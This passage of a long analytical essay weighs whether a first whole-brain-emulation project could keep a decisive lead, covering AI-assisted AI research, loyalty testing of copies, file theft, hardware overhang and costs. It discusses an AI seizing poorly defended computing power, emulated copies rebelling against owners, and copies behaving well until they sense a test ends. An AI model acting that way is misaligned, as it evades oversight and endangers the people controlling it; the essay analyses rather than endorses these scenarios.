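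James Miller defended Hanson's position by arguing that although the leader could earn more with each dollar, a rival with good long-term prospects could still borrow as much as it wanted. Shulman answered that this assumes secure contracts and property rights. A firm might be unable to approach lenders without alerting a government that would seize the technology. If a borrower set off an intelligence explosion, its creditors could no longer enforce the debt in court and would have to trust it to repay.

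Suppose an emulated engineer costs $20,000 a year to run and rents for $100,000 a year, while an equally good human engineer costs $200,000. If the leader rents emulations to anyone who will pay, Hanson is right. Using one for its own research costs the leader $20,000 in hardware and $80,000 in lost profit, which adds up to the same $100,000 a rival would pay to rent one. Renting out emulations makes the leader richer but doesn't make its research cheaper, so with $1 billion each, the leader and the rival could both have 10,000 emulated researchers for a year.

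If the leader refuses to rent emulations to rivals, a rival with $1 billion has to hire humans, and can hire only 5,000. The leader's researchers cost it at most $100,000 each, even counting the rent it gives up, so it gets at least twice as much research for the same real cost. In cash terms, the leader could run 50,000 emulations for $1 billion. Hanson's argument works only if the rival can rent emulations at the same price the leader gives up by keeping them.

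Hanson's reply can also fail when the leader does rent out emulations. Suppose the leader has enough hardware for a million emulations, but after the first 300,000 rentals, further rentals would lower the price so much that the leader would gain nothing. It loses no profit by using the other 700,000 itself, so each costs it only the $20,000 for hardware, while its rival still pays $100,000. A monopolist's opportunity cost is its marginal revenue, which is lower than the price. Marginal revenue equals the price when many firms compete to rent out emulations. Hanson's reply is therefore most convincing if emulation has already spread, and it does little to show that emulation would spread.

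Miller's point about borrowing has a similar weakness. The rival in the second case could borrow another $1 billion and hire 10,000 humans to try to keep up, but brain emulation has only a few hundred specialists, and thousands of newcomers couldn't become experts by next year. The money would be more useful for buying computers, which the leader also needs. Even if the rival couldn't yet run a single emulation, it might slow the leader down by outbidding it for hardware.

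### AI that helps to build AI

AI companies now use their own models to develop the next ones, which provides some evidence on whether a product that does research speeds up the development of its successors. On small research tasks, AI models already cost much less than human researchers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Each model worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data, and described experiments for a separate coding agent to run. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end chip. At least two human experts tried each task with the same coding agent and limits, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

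The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing time to reach comparable scores, a 2.3-fold advantage with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, while a human attempt cost $9,123. For this kind of work, running another copy is therefore already cheaper than hiring another person, as Shulman's condition requires.

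The trend depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency with computing time has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. In the two-project calculation, a doubling time of three months would turn a one-year lead into a factor of 16, while one of 14.6 months would turn it into a factor of about 1.8.

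The efficiency measure shows how quickly a model reaches a score that someone else has already reached, with no extra credit for exceeding it. Followers need that skill most. A leader has to find results that nobody has yet, so the quality of a model's final result is probably a better guide to whether a leader could pull away. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a major component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so this may reflect the tasks as much as the models.

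These tasks are easier to automate than most research because each has a clear score and quick feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, two models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Models also judged results less carefully than the best experts, who measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can pick problems worth solving. Shulman's emulated researchers would have fewer of these gaps, since a good emulation of a scientist would have the scientist's judgement.

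Evidence about whole companies is more mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, lists "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development among its main findings. Google found that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. The next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, but that around 88 per cent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim the process runs on its own.

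Both statements could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research effort to keep progressing at the same rate. AI could supply much of that effort without speeding up progress, which is the result Shulman's formula would give with a low *p*. Google may also have become quicker at turning research into products, which would speed up releases but not research.

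There is stronger evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other laboratories.

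Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. That extrapolates a long way from an estimate whose lower end is close to no change. But a doubling of pace is substantial, and it is the kind of feedback Shulman described.

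Anthropic hasn't left its competitors behind, though, partly because they have AI researchers of their own. They can also rent many of one another's models, much as in the example where Hanson's reply works. A project that kept the only working emulation to itself would have an advantage that no AI company has now. Anthropic does seem to think some of what it knows would help others catch up. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and said it did so to withhold confidential details that rivals could use to speed up their own work.

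Computing power for experiments may also limit AI-assisted research. Shulman's formula omits it, counting only the hardware that runs the researchers. Extra thinking may replace some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn had an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, think more for each experiment, it got about 1.4 times as much out of its computing time and cost 53 per cent more. The gain could be due to chance. But a laboratory with ten times as many artificial researchers may not get ten times as much done if they are waiting for the same chips.

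Suppose we change the formula so that *p* is still 1, but progress depends equally on the number of researchers and the amount of experimental capacity, and doubling only one of them raises output by a factor of √2. If experimental capacity stays fixed while the researchers multiply, knowledge grows as it would with *p* at 1/2, and the leader's relative advantage shrinks. This effect might be weaker for emulation than for AI, because many of the experiments would consist of running emulations. A design that needs half the computing power allows twice as many test runs as well as twice as many researchers, which restores the steady doubling. It wouldn't increase capacity for experiments on brain tissue in the same way, so if the leader's remaining problems were biological, its lead would probably shrink again.

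## Could a project keep its copies loyal and its files secret?

A project with the only working emulations could lose that position through its own staff or through its computers. A copy might smuggle out a file, a group of copies might fall out with the rest and set up on their own, or an outsider might break in. Concentration therefore needs cohesion inside the project as well as secrecy towards everyone else. Each helps the other, since people who believe in a project are less likely to give its secrets away. (Shulman blamed the Manhattan Project's leaks to the Soviet Union on scientists who supported communism.)

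Copying could make betrayal much rarer. Suppose a project has 1,000 human employees, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of betraying it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. If the staff are instead copies of ten people, and copies of the same person always decide alike, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. Real copies would have different experiences and sometimes decide differently, so the true figure would be between these two. But a betrayal could also involve more staff, because all hundred copies of the same person might take part.

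### Workers who accept deletion

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) developed his earlier remarks about loyal copies into a general argument. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims, much as worker ants do for a colony. He expected such groups to outproduce emulations that care mainly about their own survival.

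Part of the gain comes from avoiding tiredness. People are at their best for only a small part of the day. A project could save an emulation at its peak, start a copy from that state whenever a short job came up, and delete the copy afterwards. *Book Review*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex about a later book by Hanson, gives the example of a surgeon who gets one good night's sleep. Each copy of her operates until it tires, then a rested copy takes over, so she never has to sleep again. For a longer job, the project could save the emulation again after it had read the background material. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

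He expected more from training. A project could teach thousands of copies of one person in different ways, keep whichever learned best, delete the others and repeat the process with copies of that one. It could also alter the emulation software to mimic drugs or brain surgery. Most such changes would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. Some discoveries would work only on copies of that person, so they would be of little use to a rival that had scanned somebody else.

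All of this requires emulations that will accept being deleted many times a day. Shulman pointed out that many people who have thought about personal identity care more about psychological continuity than the survival of one body. He cited a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third believed or leaned towards believing that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might accept deletion for a cause. A soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do it a hundred million times if other copies could carry on with her life.

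The survey is weak evidence, because answering a puzzle is very different from facing imminent deletion. As Shulman acknowledged, it also asked about a person's successor, whereas a deleted worker would be replaced by a sibling, another copy of the same original. In reply to the sibling problem, he imagined Anna, who cares only about her own future selves and is about to be copied into two people. She cares about both equally, so she will want each of them to care about the other, and she has a reason to accept training beforehand that makes this more likely.

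A project needs only a few suitable people, since it can copy them. Hanson came to agree that plenty of emulations would accept short lives. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book forecasting a society of emulations, he expects copies that last a working day or less to do most of the work. He thinks emulations would regard the end of such a copy as something they had chosen not to remember. But he doesn't think they would need to be devoted to a group to accept short lives. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to the 2010 paper, he argued that an emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life before making the copy, including that its life ends when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

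If Hanson is right, ordinary firms could get most of the same productivity through contracts, so the advantage wouldn't be unique to superorganisms. His argument is weaker for a project that is still hiding its success. Such a project couldn't take a disloyal copy to court without revealing that the copy exists, so it would have to rely on loyalty or physical control of the machines.

### Choosing, testing and restoring

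Shulman's plan for keeping copies loyal begins with choosing whom to scan. In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he imagined a government choosing people for their loyalty as well as their expertise, or a chief executive choosing close friends and relatives. The project would then test the emulations far more thoroughly than anyone could test a human employee. It could offer a copy a thousand different bribes and wipe the copy's memory after each one. It could also test some copies to destruction and look for signs of disloyalty directly in the emulated brain.

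That last method probably wouldn't be available at first. A project that had emulated a brain without understanding how it produces thought wouldn't know how to recognise loyalty in the data. It would have to judge by behaviour, and a disloyal copy that suspected a test could behave well until it was over. Hanson expects this suspicion to deter theft. He describes emulations that agree to spend some of their time in simulations they can't distinguish from reality, so one that gets an unusual chance to steal something has to consider that it may be a test. The deterrent would fail if a copy found a reliable sign that its surroundings were real.

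A loyal copy might also become disloyal within days, because it read something persuasive or came to resent its work. Shulman proposed deleting each copy after a limited time and replacing it with a fresh one from the same saved state. This would stop changes from building up, but whatever the deleted copy had learned would be lost.

Losing what each copy has learned might not matter much for a surgeon, but it would for a researcher. Suppose each copy works for 40 hours before deletion and spends the first four reading its predecessors' notes. The project loses a tenth of its research time, and once the notes take 20 hours to read, it loses half. If copies could work for 2,000 hours, about a year for a human employee, the same notes would take up only 1 per cent of their time, but each copy would have a working year in which to change its mind about staying loyal. The project that Shulman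 described in 2008, whose researchers learn fast enough to leave every rival behind, is the kind that would lose the most from frequent resets.

His partial answer was that the project could let a copy learn, have earlier versions of the same person check whether its values had changed, and make it the new saved state if it passed. Drift could then enter only through versions the project had approved, and the project could examine those few minds very closely. But a change the tests missed would spread to the entire workforce. Yudkowsky worried in 2008 about emulated people "slowly going insane in the same way", and relying on one approved version would make that more likely.

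A further objection in *Shulman On Superorgs* is that copies doing different jobs learn different things, which may be hard to merge into one mind. A version chosen for all-round ability may be worse at each job than a specialist. A project that wanted specialists would have to approve a separate saved state for each and watch for changes in all of them. It could still do this for a hundred specialities, but the checking would take a lot of time.

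### Twins, factions and clans

Hanson first responded to Shulman in 2008 by asking, "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" He thought a profit-seeking project would scan people who were likely to stay sane as emulations and could do highly paid work, and that such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". He expected that learning to change human nature enough to make them that loyal would take time. Shulman doubted that profit would be the main aim, and added that emulations acting as a cartel would be more profitable anyway. He also thought the copies would have a strong reason to stick together because they would know that a split could set off uncontrolled competition between emulations. They could settle disputes by voting and force one another to accept the result.

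Neither man offered data. Twins are the closest existing thing to copies, but they are a poor comparison. Identical twins share their genes and usually a home, whereas two copies share every memory up to the moment of copying. Adult twins who quarrel have also had decades to grow apart, and a project's copies might live for only a few days. Both differences favour Shulman. Hanson's point about ideologues is harder to dismiss, because people with the same beliefs often fall out over who should lead, and two copies of an ambitious person might both want to be in charge.

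Research on human groups suggests that similarity is only part of what holds them together. Kesebir's 2019 conference talk, *Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms*, lists five properties of superorganisms: their members communicate, act as a unit, differ little in what they inherit, share a common fate and have some way of settling conflicts in the group's favour. Copies of one person would start with almost no inherited differences. The other properties would depend on how the project treated them, and Shulman's methods might weaken the common fate, because the project could delete one copy and make another the basis of next year's workforce.

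In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argued from the history of species and organisations that loyalty works much better on a small scale, and that teams and firms usually have more of it than nations. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly. Evolution has also long shaped human minds for loyal teamwork, so making them more loyal might weaken other abilities, such as mental agility. He concluded that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than present ones, but that nothing Shulman described would make one as large as a civilisation.

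That is a reasonable reply to the claim that superorganisms would run the world, but a project protecting its lead only has to hold together for as long as the lead matters, perhaps a year or two. Firms often manage that with staff who share neither memories nor values. Their example is only mildly reassuring, because an employee who leaves usually takes some knowledge, while a copy that left with its own file could be duplicated into a whole workforce. A project with a million copies would also have more staff than almost any company, and so more who might leave.

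Hanson calls all the copies of one original person a "clan". In *The Age of Em*, emulations trust their clans more than people now trust their families or an identical twin, and clans borrow money, bargain over wages and take part in politics as units. This is much more solidarity than his remark about twins suggested. To stay united, clans discourage their members from arguing or competing with each other. Hanson also expects clan nepotism to cause more trouble than family nepotism does today, and shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of firms and cities.

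A project that needed many kinds of expertise would probably have scanned several people, so its copies would form several clans, one for each person scanned. The copies of its best chip designer might trust one another completely and trust the copies of its security chief much less. They might also be far more loyal to their clan than to the project's owners. Yudkowsky thought it unrealistic that emulations who were smarter, faster and far more numerous than their owners would put up with being traded as property for more than a week. If all the copies rebelled together, one group would still control the technology. The technology would spread if they split and each side took the files, or if some of them offered copies to outsiders in return for help.

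*The Age of Em* can help us think about how clans might behave, but we can't use it to determine whether the first project would hold together. Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation, so the book starts from a world where emulation has already spread. According to *Book Review*, he also makes a modest claim for his analysis, expecting it to be a useful guide to at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and to at least 10 per cent overall.

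### What a thief would get

Someone who stole a finished emulation and the software that runs it would have the scan, the functional model and a skilled worker. The thief still wouldn't know how to scan another brain, but would have much less left to do than a rival who stole only a method.

| What the thief takes | How much there is to carry | What the rival still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A research insight | Perhaps one sentence | A scan, the rest of the functional model and hardware |
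| The complete functional model | Software, probably far smaller than a scan | A scan and hardware |
| An emulation with its software | About 8,000 terabytes for the simplest kind | Hardware |

The 8,000 terabytes is Sandberg and Bostrom's memory estimate for their simplest model, and its size gives the owner some protection against theft. At one gigabit a second, the speed of some home connections, the file would take about two years to send. A single terabyte, enough for many AI models, would take a little over two hours. A project could therefore make an emulation very slow to steal over the internet by limiting its outgoing traffic, unless the thief found a way to compress the file. But at 100 gigabits a second, which is ordinary in a data centre, the theft would take about a week. An insider could also copy the file onto roughly 270 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, which would fit in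 the boot of a family car.

Loyalty could also protect the file. Unlike stolen accounting software, a stolen emulation of an engineer might refuse to work for the thief, do the job badly or try to report the crime. Shulman made a similar point about piracy in the 2010 paper. He expected the temptation to pirate emulated labour to exceed anything software companies face now, because it would make up so much of a business's costs. Emulations that shared their owner's aims could refuse to make unlicensed copies of themselves, so the owner would depend less on patents and courts.

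A determined thief could get around this by using saved states, as a project would to test its workers. If the stolen copy refused to help, the thief could restore the file and try another threat or lie, as many times as it took. Hanson expects most emulations to fear "mind-theft" because it could lead to torture, slavery and exposed secrets. If the project had emulated its own researchers, the stolen copy might remember how the project scanned them, which would be the main thing the thief still lacked. An argument that won over the stolen copy might also work on the copies still inside the project.

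A project could limit how much each copy knew by using short-lived copies. Hanson describes a "safe", a sealed computer where copies examine private information and which lets out only one bit, in effect a yes or a no. A project could use copies this way to check a secret design, then delete them before they spoke to anyone else. That wouldn't help with the long-lived researchers who made the design, whose files a rival would most want.

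### Selling the work and keeping the worker

Shulman suggested in 2008 that a project could sell telephone services, as well as anonymous books and games, while its emulations stayed on its own computers. The amounts of data involved make this quite plausible. An uncompressed phone call needs 64 kilobits a second in each direction, so the slow gigabit connection in the earlier example could carry 10,000 calls at once. Even a thief who used all of that call traffic to smuggle out an emulation would need more than three years.

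Selling the emulations themselves is much riskier, since thieves could steal a copy from any buyer. If 200 customers each held a file and had an independent 1 per cent chance of having it stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 87 per cent. The seller could encrypt the files and supply them only in locked machines, but the locks would have to hold for years against people who had the machines in their possession and a great deal to gain from breaking into them.

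Renting out work from a central site would be enough for most office jobs. It would work less well for very fast emulations that have to deal with something outside the site. Hanson calculates that emulations running at a thousand times human speed need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. A project that wanted such emulations to work closely with others in a dozen cities would have to keep files in or near each city.

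### If attackers usually win

How long these defences would last depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the safety of emulation depends largely on this balance. They worry about attackers taking over the computers that run emulations as well as stealing the files. They judge emulation comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computing time, but expect it to be more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal. A group with one emulation and no hardware of its own could then break into other people's machines and fill them with copies.

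Poor security could leave many actors with emulation files but one of them with most of the computers, because a thief who takes over computers can also lock everyone else out of them. In the comments Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that seizes all the poorly defended computing power on the internet and then defends it against other AIs. The first emulation project could try the same with thousands of copies of a good security engineer. The copies could just as well find and repair weaknesses, and nobody knows whether attackers or defenders would gain more from their work.

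Eckersley and Sandberg think that making the technology open is safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They lean towards thinking security is achievable, and tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free software for the research that leads to emulation. If laboratories took that advice, the first project to succeed would have little left to hide except its scans and saved emulations.

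## Does it matter which part of the technology is finished last?

The part of the technology finished last affects how much the first project to succeed knows that others don't. If the scan and the functional model were public and everyone was waiting for cheaper computers, that project would have very little to hide. If everyone already had scans and computers, and one team worked out the missing rules for running the scans, that team would have a very valuable secret.

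Hanson made this argument in *Bad Emulation Advance*, a response to news that IBM had simulated a billion neurons and 10 trillion connections on a supercomputer. The machine took 500 seconds to simulate five seconds of brain activity. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was also spending at least $40 million on a chip that would imitate a mammal's brain. Hanson complained that DARPA was funding "exactly the wrong research". He wanted computing power to be the last input to arrive, and spending on hardware made that less likely.

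### Three orders of arrival

If computing power is the last part to be ready, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, expects plenty of warning, because researchers would already have emulated smaller animals but be unable to scale up to a human. Many groups could be ready by then. The first emulations would be expensive and would spread gradually, as in Hanson's 2008 scenario. Hanson worried less about unequal access to computers because many competing firms produce them. On the first day, the leading project could run only about one copy, since it would have started as soon as it could afford one.

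A rich project would still run the first emulation. If the price of computing halves every two years, a group with a tenth of the leader's budget must wait about 6.6 years to afford its own, much longer than the one-year lead Hanson had in mind in 2008. But the leader could run only ten copies by then if its budget stayed the same, and a government that wanted to catch up sooner could spend more.

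Scanning also improves fairly steadily, so Hanson expected a gradual change if scanning came last. But the scanning industry is small, and one large investment could advance it unexpectedly. The first team with a good scan could make as many copies as its hardware could run, and Hanson thought it might gain a lot of power unless it had made deals with other teams. Those teams would already have the functional model and computers, and would lack only a scan. All the teams would have good reason to agree to share the first scan while each still had a chance of making it.

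Hanson worried most about the functional model, which he called "cell modeling", being finished last. Progress there might be more random, and a burst of insight could bring emulations suddenly, perhaps without any warning, and create large inequalities in economic and military power. Sandberg adds that society might have stopped watching the field because it had seemed stuck for so long. Perhaps only one group would be ready, and it could start with a huge number of copies.

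Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), notes that Bostrom also thought the order of completion affects how much warning people get. In the comments, Grace explained that emulation might be an exception to the usual smooth progress of technology because researchers would be "stealing" a finished design. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology locked up nearby, people could improve their lock-picking tools for years without getting any of it, then get all of it at once.

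One reader of Hanson's post asked why anyone would need a scan, since a project with a detailed enough model of how brains work could simulate a baby's brain and raise it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo, estimates that emulations could run at up to about five times human speed with current connections between chips, so a twenty-year upbringing would take at least four years. The project would also need to know how a brain rewires itself as it grows up, and researchers understand the slowest changes in the brain least.

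### Hardware overhang

The number of copies of an emulation that can run on the first day depends on the hardware overhang, which is the computing power that already exists when the last missing piece of software or knowledge arrives. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* contrasts an overhang with a case where the software is ready before the hardware is cheap, so the first systems are expensive and stay rare.

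Suppose computing power at a given price doubles every two years, and the functional model arrives *d* years after the project could first afford to run one emulation. The project can then run 2^(*d*/2) copies for the same money. A ten-year delay gives 32 copies, a twenty-year delay about 1,000, and a forty-year delay about a million.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined the same problem for AI. Some researchers had argued that cheap computers would soon match the brain's computing capacity, that the software for human-level AI would follow within two decades, and that such AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. In a blog post about the work, *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) replied that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not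 improved as radically. Progress might depend on rare insights and sequential experiments, which extra researchers can't speed up much.

If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps improving in the meantime, so the breakthrough comes late and with a large hardware overhang. If software is easy, the first AI appears when someone can barely afford to run it, and at first it can expand only as fast as hardware does. Shulman and Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently that the change would be both late and smooth. Sandberg suggested working harder on scanning and neuroscience so that emulation would arrive early, while computing power was still the limit. This is close to what Hanson wanted from DARPA. Sandberg added that if the neuroscience got stuck, emulation would have an overhang too.

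*Why we need friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes AIs spreading across existing computers until they outnumber people, perhaps running thousands or millions of times faster than human minds. The memo's speed limit would prevent emulations on present hardware from running that fast, but it would not rule out a large population of them. In a note on brain emulation, Bostrom suggested that emulation might involve less overhang than AI because it is less computationally efficient than AI can be.

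An overhang makes the change faster, but its effect on who benefits is less clear. *Superintelligence 27*, a later instalment of the reading group, lists a higher chance of a singleton as one effect of a faster explosion, but also notes that plentiful hardware gives small projects a better chance. Either could happen, depending on how long the last piece of the technology stays secret. A hundred groups could start running emulations on machines they already own if it leaks within weeks, but if it stays secret for a year, its owner could have a large workforce before anyone else has an emulation.

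### Sandberg's model

Sandberg's 2014 paper estimates the order in which the parts of the technology would arrive, using a Monte Carlo model, which draws uncertain quantities at random many times and counts the results. Each of its 100,000 scenarios began with a level of biological detail, which determined how much computing an emulation would need. This level was usually near that of the detailed electrical models that the 2007 workshop favoured. The project's hardware budget was between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. Sandberg projected the price of computing by fitting S-shaped curves to random samples of historical data, so progress eventually levelled off.

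Sandberg assumed that serious work on scanning would begin at some point in the following 30 years and take about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. He assumed that work on the functional model would start at the same time, but gave its duration a standard deviation of 30 years because he found this part the hardest to estimate. An emulation would arrive when the last of the three inputs was ready.

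Sandberg ran the model with historical data compiled by Koh and Magee, and again with older data from the economist William Nordhaus.

| Result | Koh and Magee's data | Nordhaus's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing arrives last | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |
| Functional model arrives last | 35% | 51% |
| Median arrival, if emulation succeeds | 2064 | 2059 |
| Computing never becomes good enough | 20% | 51% |

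Changing just the data on past computers made a different input most likely to come last. This may be partly because many of the most demanding emulations never became affordable with Nordhaus's data, so they weren't counted. The model is a poor guide to the order. Sandberg wrote that people should be very skeptical of its predictions, since it mostly combines his own guesses. He also thought that we probably can't estimate how long it will take to solve an open-ended problem, such as the functional model, until we know what kind of problem it is.

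The model is more useful for showing how much the order matters. Sandberg counted how many emulations a million dollars would run when the last input arrived. If computing arrived last, the number had to be between 0.001 and 1, because the project could only just afford one emulation. If scanning or the functional model arrived last, the number could be enormous. The most tightly clustered half of the scenarios stayed below 1,000, but the top quarter reached several billion and the top tenth 10^16. Sandberg wasn't sure how plausible these extremes were. The largest numbers came from scenarios where the brain was unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough followed decades of cheaper computing.

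### What looks last now

Computing looks less likely to come last than it did in 2014. AI companies have committed many hundreds of billions of dollars to it, while annual spending on brain emulation is in the low tens of millions by the memo's estimate. Hanson has much more reason to worry about the AI companies' spending than about DARPA's $40 million chip.

The memo estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, mostly to hold the state of its connections in memory. It uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 emulations if the chips did nothing else. A project with 1 per cent of the chips could run 20. So there would be little overhang if the other inputs were ready now. The forecast for the end of 2027 is 100 million, and if the stock then doubled every year, it would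 be enough for about 2.5 million emulations by the end of 2036. Growth may well be slower, but every year of waiting for the functional model would add to the overhang.

Scanning is a long way from ready. The largest pieces of mouse and human brain mapped in full detail are about a cubic millimetre each, and a whole human brain is more than a million times larger. But Zanichelli and colleagues consider mapping a whole mammalian brain technically challenging but not fundamentally limited. Technicians can take as long as they need to image preserved tissue, and a project with more money can buy more microscopes.

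Recording every spike in a living brain is harder, and nobody has done it for any animal. Researchers have come closest in young zebrafish, where they recorded about 80 per cent of the brain, and in *C. elegans*, where they recorded roughly half the neurons. These recordings last minutes or hours and usually sample too slowly to catch individual spikes. For mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues expect severe physical constraints on such recording for the foreseeable future. A project would therefore have to infer much of what a human neuron does from its structure and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably.

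Researchers haven't agreed on what the functional model must contain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* says there is no official list, but argues for including some non-neuronal cells, as well as modulatory systems such as hormones. Most current models leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits behave. Existing sensors detect only a small fraction of the hundreds of known neuromodulatory signals.

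The functional model is therefore the part most likely to be finished last, though not by a wide margin. According to the memo, scanning could still take longer if finding the missing rules requires relatively few measurements.

### How connections change

Researchers understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds. They know less about how its connections strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and even less about how the brain adds and removes connections over days and weeks. Most demonstrations of brain emulation leave these changes out. The memo compares these demonstrations to an AI model whose weights no longer change after training. Such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't learn or form new memories.

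The slower changes are hard to measure because researchers would have to follow particular connections in an intact brain for hours or days. The methods with enough resolution destroy the tissue, so they can image it only once. Neurons in a dish are easier to measure repeatedly, but they may not behave as they would in a brain.

Small errors in these rules could have large effects. According to the memo, antidepressants alter emotional processing, some sedatives impair memory, and lack of sleep badly disrupts learning, whereas people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might seem coherent at first but gradually become less like the original person, as someone might change after years on a drug. A project that had chosen its staff for loyalty would have particular reason to worry about such changes.

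Short-lived copies would make the problem easier. A copy that a project deletes after one working day could work without most of the brain changes that take weeks, though it would still need to remember in the afternoon what it had read in the morning. A project might therefore be able to sell a day's work well before it could produce an emulation that lived for years, but its emulated researchers would be bad at learning from one week to the next.

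This also gives outsiders more warning than Hanson's burst of insight would. Someone would probably demonstrate a human emulation that could hold a short conversation before anyone had one that could remember the conversation the next day. To find out whether an emulation stays sane for a year, a project has to run it for a simulated year, which would take more than two months at five times human speed.

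### One insight or many measurements

According to the memo, finding the missing rules will require many records of how a neuron of a given type, in a given state, changes after receiving certain inputs for a certain time. Researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, then preserve them and read out their molecules. Each measurement destroys the neuron, and the next batch takes one to three months to mature. Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. The memo's rough cost estimates, made with help from the AI model Claude, are about $100 million for a million measurements and $5–10 billion for a hundred million.

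Work like this would look gradual, since laboratories could divide the types of neuron among themselves and other people could follow their progress. According to the memo, the rules would mostly need to be worked out once for the whole field rather than again for every brain, because most differences between individuals are probably in their wiring. If the laboratories published their results, every group with a scan and enough computers would receive the last input at about the same time. With a large overhang, the change could then be very fast and still involve many actors, a combination that Hanson's three cases don't include.

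Zanichelli and colleagues recommend that researchers record activity, map connections and identify molecules in the same small animals, use these data to learn how structure determines function, and then apply what they learn to mammals. This strategy would suit sharing, but nobody has to follow it. A company that had paid for a hundred million measurements would have little reason to publish them. A rival couldn't guess the results, and repeating the work would probably take about a year unless the rival bought more equipment than the leader had. The finished rules would be small enough to steal, but until someone stole them, the company would have bought itself the kind of lead Hanson feared.

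A single insight could still complete emulation. Someone might discover that most of the molecular detail makes no difference, or find a way to predict how a connection will change from the proteins it contains. Bostrom thought AI might similarly be completed by one key idea after everything else was ready. A comment on *Superintelligence 6*, Grace's summary of that chapter, calls this conceivable but rare at a large scale. If the measurements were public, other groups could look for the same insight in them. A single idea could complete emulation and stay secret for years, but this seems less likely than a private collection of data.

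Finding the last rule might also reveal that something else is missing. Suppose a project learns that memory depends on a protein its technicians never stained for. Since the scan destroyed the brain, the project may have to scan someone else. If the rule also requires simulating the chemistry inside each neuron, every emulation will need far more computing than planned. The project would then have to wait for a new scan or cheaper computers, and so would any rival that had heard about the protein.

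## What would it cost to scan and run a human brain, and who could pay?

An emulation project would pay for its functional model once, for a scan once per person, and for computing every hour that each copy runs. A rival could avoid the first two costs by stealing the model and scans, which are files, but it would still have to pay for computing. A group that couldn't afford to produce the first emulation might therefore still obtain one later, but how much it could do with it would depend on how much computing it could afford.

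The 2026 memo estimates all three, though it gives several figures only to the nearest power of ten.

| What the project pays for | How often | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Functional model | Once | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Scan by expansion microscopy | Once per person | $4 billion |
| Scan by electron microscopy | Once per person | $100 billion |
| Computing | Every hour, for each copy | $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year |

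### Finding the rules

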